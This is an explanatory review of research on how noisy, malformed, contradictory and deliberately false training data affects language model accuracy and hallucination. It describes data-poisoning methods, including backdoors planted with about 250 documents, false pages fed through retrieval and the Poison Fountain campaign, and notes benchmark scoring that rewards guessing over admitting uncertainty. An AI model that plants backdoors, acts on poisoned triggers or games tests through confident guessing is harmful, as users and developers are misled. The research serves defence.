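# Lowering a language model's accuracy with bad training data: noise, contradictions, malformed samples and hallucination

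## What bad training data is and how its effects are measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from training data, which is text that developers collect mostly from the web and can run to trillions of words. Any collection that large contains some pages that are garbled, contradict one another, or are wrong. People can also add bad text on purpose, which is called data poisoning. Both accidental and deliberate bad text may make the model less accurate, and the size of the effect depends on the kind of bad text, its quantity, and the stage of training where it appears.

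### The stages of training

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token in a very large corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed this rule in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, training their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens.

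Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Developers can extend its knowledge through continual pretraining, which applies the same next-token objective to new text such as recent news or medical articles. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples, usually questions with answers. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It typically starts with fine-tuning on good answers, then moves to preference training, in which developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer when comparing pairs.

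Bad text can enter at each stage of training because each stage has its own data. Pretraining uses web pages, while post-training relies on answers and comparisons that developers commission or generate. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that a later stage can also overwrite part of what an earlier one taught. Because full pretraining is expensive, many researchers fine-tune a finished model or resume pretraining from a saved copy. Souly and colleagues pretrained some models from scratch and, to reduce costs, resumed others from a checkpoint halfway through training. A result from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples may not hold for pretraining on billions of tokens.

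### Next-token loss

The standard measure of a model during pretraining is next-token loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

Suppose the text is "Water boils at 100", and after "Water" the model gives "boils" a probability of 0.1, then gives "at" 0.8 and "100" 0.5. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.22 and 0.69, and their average, the loss, is 1.07. If further training raises the probability of "100" to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.88. A lower loss means better predictions. Some studies report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.07 gives a perplexity of 2.9, meaning that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among three tokens. A model that has learned nothing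 and gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a loss of 10.8.

Researchers usually measure the effect of bad data by training one model on clean text and another on text with bad samples mixed in, then comparing the two on clean text that neither has seen. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured loss this way in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. Loss on contaminated text would reflect both the damage to the model and the difficulty of predicting the bad samples.

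Loss is a poor measure of factual accuracy because it averages over every token. Suppose a single token in a 1,000-token article carries the answer to a question. If bad data lowers the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.01, the loss on the article rises by only 0.0045, but the model will get the question wrong almost every time. Researchers therefore also ask the model questions and count the correct answers. Ru and colleagues caution that loss alone does not determine how well a model does on later tasks. At the other extreme, bad data can cause loss divergence, a failure in which the loss rises during training and does not recover. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) produced it with random noise in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*.

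### What counts as a hallucination

In the broad sense, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible falsehoods in general. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), but his birthday is in autumn.

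Other researchers use the word for something narrower. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Their measurement has several steps:

- They put each question to the model in several differently worded prompts. A fact that the model gets right every time is known, a fact it never gets right is unknown, and they discard everything in between.
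- They fine-tune the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts.
- They test it on a separate set of known facts that they kept out of the fine-tuning.

They measure hallucination by the fall in accuracy on that last set. This captures knowledge the model has lost, but not what it makes up about things it never knew, such as an invented birthday.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, uses another definition, which separates hallucination from factual error. An extrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic one is output inconsistent with the text in the prompt. In the paper's example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. The answer is wrong because it is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* does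 not count it as a hallucination. By the same rule, a model that repeats a falsehood someone planted in its training data is not hallucinating.

| What the model does | Kalai and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a birthday that it never learned | Hallucination | Hallucination | Not counted |
| Repeats a falsehood from its fine-tuning data, after answering correctly before | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
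| Gives an answer that was true when its training data ended | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not counted |

Definitions of hallucination differ less when the training data is clean. Kalai and colleagues note that a common alternative definition covers any output not grounded in the training data, and that their mathematical results also apply to it because they assume all the training data is valid. If every training document is true, none of them can support a false statement. Once the data contains falsehoods, a model can repeat one, and that output is false but still grounded in the training data. A study of poisoning can therefore report a large rise in hallucination or none, depending on which definition it adopts. Published tests also use different definitions, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences between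 their scores partly reflect this.

### Four kinds of bad sample

Random noise is text or labels drawn by chance, with no pattern that a model can learn. Ru and colleagues drew token numbers at random from the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and made about 100 of the tokens more frequent than the rest, as happens in real garbage text. When every token in random text is equally likely, no model can achieve a lower expected loss than it would by giving every token the same probability.

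A malformed sample is ordinary text that was damaged on its way into the corpus. The most common cause is a decoding error, in which software reads a file with the wrong character table and turns each apostrophe into a short string of accented letters and symbols. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) describes such passages in MS MARCO, a collection that researchers use to test search systems. Many of these passages are also missing the first letter after a full stop, as in "benefits.his is". The labels in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens, cover other types of damage: leftover HTML code, broken tables and formulas, and menus that the extraction software mistook for content.

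Decoding errors are worth distinguishing from random noise because they follow a rule. The same apostrophe always becomes the same string, so a model can learn to predict it. Ru and colleagues, however, count decoding errors as a source of random noise.

Contradictory statements are claims that cannot all be true, and they occur even in carefully edited sources. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep et al., 2025) gives an example. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia, had an AI system flag possible conflicts and checked the flagged facts by hand. They confirmed conflicts for 23 of the facts, or 3.3%. The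 true rate is probably higher, since the system can miss conflicts. In a larger set of inconsistencies that they compiled, more than half were numerical, and many of those were off by one.

Coherent falsehoods are false statements that agree with one another or follow one rule, which gives the model a regular but wrong pattern to learn. Examples include a thousand web pages that all name Lyon as the capital of France, or a set of multiplication exercises in which every answer is too high by one. The term describes how the bad samples relate to each other. A corpus that includes the Lyon pages would usually be contradictory as a whole, because most corpora also contain text that correctly names Paris.

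The amount of bad data in a corpus can be measured as a poison share, which is bad data as a fraction of all training data, or as a poison count, which is the absolute number of bad documents. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. For the same count of 250, the share is more than twenty times smaller in their 13-billion-parameter model (0.00016% of the training text) than in their 600-million-parameter model (0.0035%).

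The share of bad data also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, examined PDF files from a 2021 crawl by Common Crawl, whose web archive supplies much pretraining text. A storage limit had truncated 23% of the files, but those files, when complete, held 63% of the text. Most of the damage was lost text, since one widely used program could extract none from 72% of the truncated files it processed. After Common Crawl raised the limit in March 2025, the share of PDFs truncated in its crawls fell from 25.7% to 6.8%.

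### The aims and limits of an attacker

The same kinds of bad training data can appear by accident or be planted deliberately. The standard terms for deliberate cases come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, and sorts these attacks by aim.

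**Availability poisoning** degrades a model on all inputs. It is also called an indiscriminate attack or an accuracy degradation attack. Spam filters were an early target. In 2008, researchers showed that filling spam with words typical of legitimate email could make a filter trained on it useless, because the filter began to block legitimate email as well.

**Targeted poisoning** changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs. It might change a language model's answers about one company or one medicine without affecting its other answers.

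**Backdoor poisoning** trains a model to misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so ordinary tests can miss the fault.

The official terms fit language models imperfectly. Vassilev and colleagues developed their account of availability poisoning for predictive systems, such as filters and classifiers. In the part on generative AI, they list data poisoning as a threat to availability in the index and diagram, but their passage on data poisoning covers only targeted attacks and backdoors. They define an availability breakdown in generative AI as a disruption of "timely and consistent access" to a system's outputs or functions. A chatbot that replies promptly but is wrong more often than before does not fit that definition well.

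The aims can also overlap. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The useless output resembles the effect of an availability attack, but the attack is a backdoor because the models write normally at all other times. The distinction affects what counts as success. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists "clean performance", a model's performance on unpoisoned inputs, among the standard measures of an attack. Someone planting a backdoor wants clean performance to stay high to avoid suspicion, while someone trying to lower accuracy in general wants it to fall.

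Most studies of poisoned pretraining assume a weak attacker, who can add or change some documents but cannot see or control the training. This attacker does not know which documents will survive the developer's filters, how much clean text will surround them, or what post-training will follow. He et al. argue that assuming even this much access is often unjustified, because developers clean their web data heavily and supervise the production of post-training data. Souly et al. think an attacker could realistically poison pretraining data by changing the public web, but are less sure about fine-tuning data.

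### False pages that a chatbot reads when it answers

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the web or a document collection and places the text of pages that seem relevant in the prompt before the model answers. If one of those pages is false, the answer may be false too, even when nothing is wrong with the training data. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish training data control, an attacker's ability to insert or modify training samples, from resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model takes in when it is used.

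Contamination at search time affects only the questions for which the software retrieves the false page, and it stops when the page disappears from the results, because the model's parameters never changed. Contamination at training time alters the parameters, so it persists after the page is gone and even when search is off. A chatbot repeating a false claim from yesterday's news is therefore weak evidence of poisoned training data, unless it also repeats the claim without search. One page can have both effects if a chatbot retrieves it today and a crawler later collects it for the next model's pretraining.

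## The main views on how dangerous bad training data is

Researchers and activists disagree about how much damage bad training data can do. Some think a few hundred documents can compromise a model of any size, while others think large models tolerate most bad text or that developers can remove it. Researchers who study hallucination trace much of it to causes other than bad data. Others worry most about plausible falsehoods, which can change a model's answers without making the model look broken.

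### A small number of documents is enough

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. This would make larger corpora harder to poison, because an attacker would need ten times as much poison for a corpus ten times larger. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reject this assumption. In their experiments, the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models and corpora grew.

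They conclude that attacks become easier with scale. A larger corpus includes more of the web, which gives an attacker more places to plant text, while the amount of text the attacker needs to plant hardly changes. They suggest that dilution fails to protect large models because these models also learn more from each example.

The researchers stress how little effort poisoning takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can publish text that may end up in training data. Anthropic calls writing 250 malicious documents trivial compared with writing millions. Nolan (2025), in *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, quotes Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the study, as saying that defenders should stop relying on the size of a dataset to protect them. Mavroudis wants AI companies to check where their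 training data comes from, as manufacturers do with their supplies. He also fears that a model could become less helpful whenever a user's language or interests suggest that they belong to a particular group.

Anthropic does not know whether the finding holds for models larger than those in the study, or for more complex behaviour such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier researchers found harder to produce. It considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must choose their samples first and defenders can then inspect both the data and the finished model. It thinks attackers find it harder to get poisoned samples into the training set than to write enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

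Some activists hope to make future models too unreliable to be useful by corrupting their training data, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. One campaign, Poison Fountain, began in January 2026 and asks website owners to link to pages of corrupted text so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Futurism quotes its premise that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species". SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the campaign was inspired by research on how practical poisoning is.

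The activists see value even in temporary damage. In a discussion titled *Poison Fountain* on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter could not imagine AI developers ever giving up. Another replied that any period in which AI is worse gains time for "a real action" against it.

However, the backdoor research gives this plan only limited support. Poison Fountain is meant to spoil a model's ordinary answers, which a backdoor leaves intact. The number of documents that can plant a hidden behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how many it would take to lower accuracy in general.

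### Large models and data cleaning absorb most bad text

Mohri and Duchi (2026) make the boldest case that models can tolerate bad text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, they argue that, with enough computing power, "the best data filter is no data filter". In their experiments, large models that trained for long enough even benefited from nominally poor text, because they could extract useful information from it. The title refers to the AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods built on human judgement tend to lose to simpler ones that make better use of growing computing power. Mohri and Duchi think the same may happen to hand-designed filters.

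Their argument applies when a developer has plenty of computing power but is short of text, so that throwing text away is a loss. They found that junk did lower performance when there was less computing power.

Ru and colleagues propose an explanation for why random noise does little harm. They assume that ordinary text and gibberish never begin the same way, so a model can treat them as separate cases. Gibberish is also so hard to predict that a model gains little by fitting it, so the best parameters for the mixed corpus are still good for clean text. They use the same reasoning to explain why one model can learn many languages, even though each may act as noise when the model learns the others. But they contrast random noise with low-quality and AI-generated text, on which longer training typically makes a model worse.

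Other researchers put more trust in cleaning the data. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad data at scale, rather than by selecting a tiny, excellent subset. Small collections of excellent text lack variety, so they are more useful as examples for training a filter than as training data for the model itself. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) cites evidence that noisy text can weaken pretraining, but also that stricter filtering raises quality while reducing coverage.

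These researchers disagree with Mohri and Duchi about whether filtering is worthwhile, but both positions give a large developer reason not to worry about crude junk, since either a filter removes it or a sufficiently large model tolerates it. Neither argument covers well-written false text.

In heise's *Like peeing in the sea*, software developer Xe Iaso argues against poisoning by comparing it to one person peeing in the sea, which remains a sea. Iaso also objects that poisoning may waste resources. heise notes that she has a commercial interest, because her company offers a different protection against crawlers, a program called Anubis. It makes a visitor's browser solve a computing puzzle, which becomes expensive for anyone sending out large numbers of bots.

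Heise replies that it might make a difference if people all over the world did the same. It points to reports that Russia runs many websites to supply AI models with selected information, both in training and through live search. This example is weaker evidence about training data than it appears, because the websites could influence models' answers through live search alone.

### Much hallucination has other causes

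Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would make false statements even if its training data contained no errors, because some facts follow no pattern. For example, a model cannot infer a person's birthday from other facts about them, so it cannot reliably give the date if its training data rarely or never includes it. But the data includes many other birthdays, so the model can still produce a date that looks right.

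Post-training could teach the model to admit that it does not know. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty, and cleaner training data would not remove this incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the main tests should penalize wrong answers, with the penalty stated in the instructions.

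They also count bad data, which they call "garbage in, garbage out", as a cause of error, and expect real corpora, which contain mistakes, to produce more errors than they calculated for clean data. They note that post-training reduces some of the errors that models copy from training data, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Fine-tuning on accurate examples could also cause hallucinations. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the common conjecture that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know trains it to give answers that its own knowledge does not support. Once a model had learned such facts, it made more mistakes on other questions, including ones it could previously answer. The researchers think a model acquires most of its facts in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to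 use them. They propose stopping training early or leaving out the unfamiliar facts.

This evidence concerns new facts rather than false ones. Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts but decided against it because they feared these might behave differently from real ones.

### Plausible falsehoods are the greater danger

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, describe a different threat, false statements that read like ordinary facts. They start from the illusory truth effect, a finding in psychology that people judge a statement to be truer after hearing it repeatedly, even if they know the correct answer. They use this only as an analogy, and propose that the mechanism in a language model is next-token training, where each repetition of a false answer makes that answer a more probable continuation. Unlike random noise, repeated misinformation therefore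 pushes a model towards a particular answer.

Some researchers call a model's preference between two competing answers its belief. A model that gives "Marseille" a higher probability than "Paris" as the capital of France believes the false answer in this sense. The researchers concluded from their experiments that repeated falsehoods replace one belief with another instead of making the model undecided. They distinguish this from hallucinations that arise when a model is uncertain, because the model has learned a definite wrong answer.

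Churina and colleagues think developers could miss the change for two reasons. Filters look for obvious problems such as spam and abuse, and a fluent paragraph about Marseille contains neither. A general test after training may also show little of the change, because it measures overall ability and includes few questions about the affected facts. They therefore recommend tests that directly compare the probabilities of true and false answers, so developers can notice a shift before the wrong answer appears in the output.

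Their results support only part of the claim that general performance survives. Scores on tests of truthfulness and alignment mostly stayed level, but commonsense reasoning got much worse. Some poisoned models also ignored formatting instructions or, late in training, fell into repetitive loops when asked to justify an answer. A developer who ran a broad set of tests would probably have noticed a problem, but not which facts had changed. The training text also consisted entirely of statements about the chosen facts, which would make up a much smaller share of an ordinary corpus.

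### Where the views are compatible

Many of the apparent contradictions disappear once one compares what each group studied.

| Research | Data of interest | Outcome of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Trigger phrases followed by unwanted output, such as gibberish | Behaviour with and without the trigger |
| Ru and colleagues | Random noise | Loss on clean text and accuracy on later tasks |
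| Mohri and Duchi | Low-quality and irrelevant text | Whether filtering helps large models |
| Kalai and colleagues | Error-free text | The errors that remain |
| Gekhman and colleagues | True facts that are new to the model | Answers to other questions |
| Churina and colleagues | Plausible false answers | Preference for the true or the false answer |

Souly and colleagues and Ru and colleagues both put random tokens into pretraining data. Their results seem opposed but are compatible. Models in both studies still handled ordinary text well. The backdoor documents differed in that the gibberish always followed the same phrase, and a model can learn that association from few examples.

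The hallucination claims are also compatible with the warnings about poisoning. Kalai and colleagues describe errors that would remain even if the training data were perfectly cleaned, and poisoned data could add to them. Likewise, a large model might tolerate vast amounts of junk and still learn a false answer that many well-written pages repeat.

### The questions in dispute

- **Does the kind of sample matter more than the amount?** Iaso's comparison with the sea treats poison as something that clean data dilutes, whatever it contains. Churina and colleagues expect repeated, consistent falsehoods to do something that random noise cannot. If they are right, a total for "bad data" that combines the two will predict little.

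- **Does the share of bad data matter, or the count?** For backdoors, Souly and colleagues argue that the count decides. Churina and colleagues instead varied the share of false statements among all statements about the same facts, and found that a larger share changed more answers. Both could be right: clean text rarely contains the trigger phrase, so nothing contradicts the backdoor, whereas a false claim about Paris competes with many true ones.

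- **Does damage spread to questions that the bad data never touched?** Kaplan and colleagues think new facts mainly disturb stored facts about similar things, which would keep the damage local. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence of wider effects, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

- **Can a developer tell an attack from an accident?** Anthropic's confidence in defenders rests on their ability to inspect the data and the model after the attacker has acted. Mavroudis is less reassuring about subtle attacks: he told Nolan that a model that stops responding is fairly easy to detect, but one that is merely "handicapped" is harder. A rise in wrong answers would not settle the matter, since Kalai and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues describe ways in which true data can produce them.

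## How much harm random, malformed and worthless text does

In experiments, the damage from bad text depends heavily on where it appears and what it resembles. Random tokens in separate passages hardly raise a language model's loss, but the same kind of noise scattered through ordinary documents can make training fail. Readable text full of useless facts can keep a model from learning most of the useful facts it would otherwise have learned. These experiments mainly measured loss, stored facts and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about whether a model invents answers.

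### Random text kept apart from ordinary text

Ru and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on OpenWebText, a corpus of 8 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They appended random tokens to the corpus so that these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. Each model trained on about 197 billion tokens, so it went through its corpus 20 to 25 times.

On clean text, the loss was about 0.2% higher with 5% noise and about 1% higher with 20% noise. If the loss were 3, these increases would be 0.006 and 0.03. No run failed, and the loss kept falling as training continued. The result was similar for a 774-million-parameter version, whose loss after 100,000 steps was 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without.

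To explain this, the researchers treat the corpus as a mixture, in which α is the share of noise:

P(mixed) = (1 − α) × P(clean) + α × P(noise)

For a context x, meaning the tokens so far, and a next token w, the best prediction on the mixed corpus is

P(w | x) = [(1 − α) × P(clean)(x, w) + α × P(noise)(x, w)] / [(1 − α) × P(clean)(x) + α × P(noise)(x)]

If x never occurs in the noise, both noise terms are zero and the factor (1 − α) cancels, leaving the best prediction for clean text. Suppose "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" 90% of the time in clean text. If no random passage contains that phrase, the best predicted probability of "Paris" stays at 0.9, however much noise the corpus contains. If a random token followed the phrase in 5% of its appearances, that probability would fall to about 0.855.

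Ru and colleagues assume that random text and normal text never share a context. This cannot be quite true of the first token or two, since a random passage can also begin with "The", but a few more tokens are usually enough to tell the two apart.

Separate contexts do not settle the matter, because a model uses the same parameters for clean text and noise. Fitting the noise better could still make it worse at clean text. Ru and colleagues therefore consider a model that gives up a small amount of probability, ε, on clean tokens and gains ε/k on noise tokens. They prove that this trade raises the total loss whenever

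α ≤ k × p(noise) / (p(clean) + k × p(noise))

Here p(clean) and p(noise) are the typical probabilities that a model trained only on clean text gives to the correct token in each kind of text. Random tokens are so hard to predict that k is large, which means the model would have to get much worse at predicting clean text to get slightly better at predicting noise. Below the threshold, the best parameters for the mixed corpus are also the best for clean text. But the proof covers only the best possible model and does not show that training will reach it.

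### The accuracy drop came from a different kind of noise

Ru and colleagues warn against relying on loss alone because accuracy on later tasks dropped by about 1.5% in a model they trained with Gaussian noise. They drew the noise's token numbers from a bell curve around the middle of the vocabulary, so about 95% of the noise came from some 2,000 of the 50,000 tokens.

They tested the models on four classification tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive and identifying the topic of a message. They left each model's parameters unchanged and trained a small classifier on its internal features. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two types of classifier.

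| Noise in the training data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16 | 71.02 |
| 1% random | 71.28 | 71.55 |
| 5% random | 71.13 | 70.93 |
| 20% random | 71.26 | 71.26 |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.78 | 71.08 |

Noise from the whole vocabulary made no clear difference, even at 20%. Gaussian noise lowered the score by 1.4 points with the linear classifier but did not lower it with the two-layer network. The useful information was apparently still in the model, in a form that a linear classifier could not fully use. The model trained with Gaussian noise also had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained with 5% random noise, so the loss did not reflect its lower score.

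These tasks measure how well a model represents the sentiment or topic of a text. They do not test factual knowledge, so the results cannot show whether random noise makes a model hallucinate.

### Most of the cost is the clean text that noise replaces

A second experiment suggests why the loss rises at all. Xu Guo and colleagues, in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training*, trained a 160-million-parameter model on C4, a filtered web corpus. They replaced some of the training sequences with random tokens and kept the total amount of text the same, so more noise meant less clean text.

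| Share of random sequences | Loss after 10,000 steps | Loss after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 |

After 10,000 steps, the model trained with 50% noise had a loss 0.191 higher than the model trained without noise, but it had trained on only half as much clean text. After 20,000 steps, it had trained on the same amount of clean text as the clean model had at 10,000 steps, and its loss was 3.656, which was 0.029 higher than the clean model's. This suggests that about 85% of the original increase came from missing clean text and 15% from the noise itself. The comparison is rough, because the longer run had twice as many steps and a different learning-rate schedule.

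Ru and colleagues likewise found a smaller gap when they compared models after the same amount of training on clean text. Their models had also been trained on the corpus many times over, so losing some of that repetition did little harm. The 160-million-parameter model was trained on only about 650 million tokens in the shorter runs, so each missing page probably mattered more.

Noise that raises average loss only slightly can affect predictions of particular words more. Guo and colleagues also trained a billion-parameter model and tested it on LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage from the wider context. With 15% noise, the model's perplexity rose from 114 to 160. Its accuracy on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 62.7% to 61.6%, a drop close to the variation between repeated runs.

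### Random tokens scattered through documents

Zhang and colleagues found that noise can make training diverge. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on part of the data that Meta used for its Llama 4 models, with random tokens inserted into the documents. Because the same set-up can succeed or fail by chance, they ran each one 20 times with different random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

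Training diverged much more often when the noise contained fewer different tokens. The researchers tested this on a 540-million-parameter model with 55% noise, drawing the noise from the full vocabulary of 200,000 tokens or from smaller sets, down to five tokens. The choice of those five tokens hardly mattered, and very common tokens had about the same effect as tokens that never appeared in the clean text. Inserting noise between existing tokens caused more failures than overwriting them.

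Zhang and colleagues then compared models of different shapes, using inserted noise drawn from five tokens. Making a model wider, so that it represents each token with more numbers, had little effect on its stability, but adding layers led to many more failures. The least stable model, with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters, diverged in three of its 20 runs when only 5% of its training tokens were noise.

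A smaller model, with 540 million parameters and ten layers, tolerated far more noise. It never diverged at 30% noise but always did at 70%. Among the runs that did not diverge, those with more noise had higher loss on clean tokens.

### Why the two studies reached different results

Zhang and colleagues attribute the milder results of Ru and colleagues to the kind of noise they used. Several other conditions also differed.

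| | Ru and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million and 774 million | 480 million to 5.2 billion |
| Position of the noise | Separate text after the clean corpus | Among the tokens of ordinary documents |
| Noise vocabulary | All of GPT-2's vocabulary | Five tokens in the most harmful setting |
| Share of noise | 1% to 20% | 5% to 70% |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.0185 |
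| Main criterion | Loss on clean text | Proportion of runs that diverge |

The assumption that noise and clean text appear in separate contexts fails when the noise is inside documents. A noise token can then follow any phrase, and the model cannot predict where. With 5% noise, it must assign about 5% of its probability to noise at every position, which alone raises the loss on clean tokens by about 0.05 (−ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051). Ru and colleagues measured an increase about a tenth as large when the same share of noise was in separate text. The calculation explains a higher loss, but not why training becomes unstable.

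The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, may have contributed to the instability. High rates can make training diverge even on clean text. Zhang and colleagues' highest rate was about 30 times that of Ru and colleagues, though the two are not directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues used a scaling method that adjusts the rate to the model's width. For the experiments on noise type and model shape, they also planned the learning rate for a run of 15 trillion tokens but stopped after about 5 billion, so the rate had barely begun to fall from its peak.

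The learning rate was workable for clean text, however. The 540-million-parameter model trained safely on clean data at a rate of about 0.03 and diverged only at higher rates, so it was the noise that made the setting unsafe. Internal measurements also differ between divergence caused by noise and divergence caused by a high learning rate.

The results conflict less than they first appear to. Zhang and colleagues saw no failures in their 540-million-parameter model at 30% noise, even with the most harmful kind. Ru and colleagues used at most 20% of a milder noise, so one would not expect their smaller model to fail either. Neither result shows how a very deep commercial model would respond to noise in a real web corpus.

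QK-layernorm can also prevent this failure. It rescales the vectors that a model compares to determine which earlier tokens are relevant. When Zhang and colleagues added it to the 540-million-parameter model, no runs diverged, even at 70% noise. They still recommend cleaning the data first, because clean data gave the lowest loss.

Divergence is a poor outcome for an attacker who wants to lower accuracy unnoticed, because a developer would see the loss rise during training and could return to an earlier checkpoint. The attack would waste time and computing power, but the developer would be unlikely to release the damaged model.

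### Malformed text

Real malformed text falls between random noise and ordinary writing. Much of a damaged page may still be readable, and the damage often follows a pattern, so the percentages from experiments with random tokens do not directly apply to malformed text.

Scanned books provide some direct evidence, because the optical character recognition (OCR) software that turns images of pages into text sometimes misreads letters. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Its compilers searched for signs of misreading, such as a symbol inside a word or a digit attached to a letter. They flagged 1.83% of the words in the scanned texts, but also 0.26% in a carefully transcribed collection, where the flags were presumably false alarms. Subtracting the second figure from the first gave an estimated error rate of 1.57%.

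This method misses any error that produces a normal-looking word, so the true rate is probably higher. The errors were also spread thinly, and no document was mostly noise. The compilers removed only the bad lines because discarding whole documents would have lost much more good text.

*An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022) used Dutch, English, French and German texts that existed in both a scanned version and a version corrected by hand. The researchers trained the same type of model from scratch on each version, then checked whether the two models placed the same words close together in their internal representations. Agreement fell steeply as scan quality declined. BERT and ALBERT, which use the transformer design behind modern language models, were often less resilient than simpler methods that learn from which words occur together.

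This suggests that misread letters can do more damage than separate random passages, at least in small corpora. But BERT and ALBERT learn by filling in missing words, not by predicting the next token. The transformer models also did best on German, the largest corpus, so more data may have made them less sensitive to the errors. The study compared word representations and did not test whether the models answered questions correctly.

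Other types of damage have only rough equivalents in the experiments:

- **Decoding errors.** Ru and colleagues opened working websites with the wrong character decoding and saw that a few tokens became very frequent. They copied this feature in their noise, but put the tokens in random order, so it lacks the regular pattern of real decoding errors.
- **Hash strings.** These are codes such as "4f2a9c1e0d", which software uses to identify files. Zhang and colleagues chose small noise vocabularies partly because such strings use only digits and a few letters. Their synthetic noise was harsher than most real cases, since they scattered it through every document.
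- **Truncation.** A document that ends too early mainly costs the corpus the missing text, as Foppiano found with PDF files. The remaining text may be perfectly good.

### Short, popular and shallow posts

A model can learn little from a text even when it is fluent. Guo and colleagues ranked pages from FineWeb, a large web dataset, by how hard they were for another model to predict. The worst third included lists of bank branch codes, credit advertisements and a page for booking a casino as an event venue. Social media posts are another common example.

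Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial posts from Twitter, now X, make models worse. They continued pretraining four finished models on about 1.2 million tokens of posts, repeated three times, and then briefly fine-tuned them on instructions. They defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares in total, and the comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the quality definition, an AI model sorted posts into junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, and thoughtful or informative writing.

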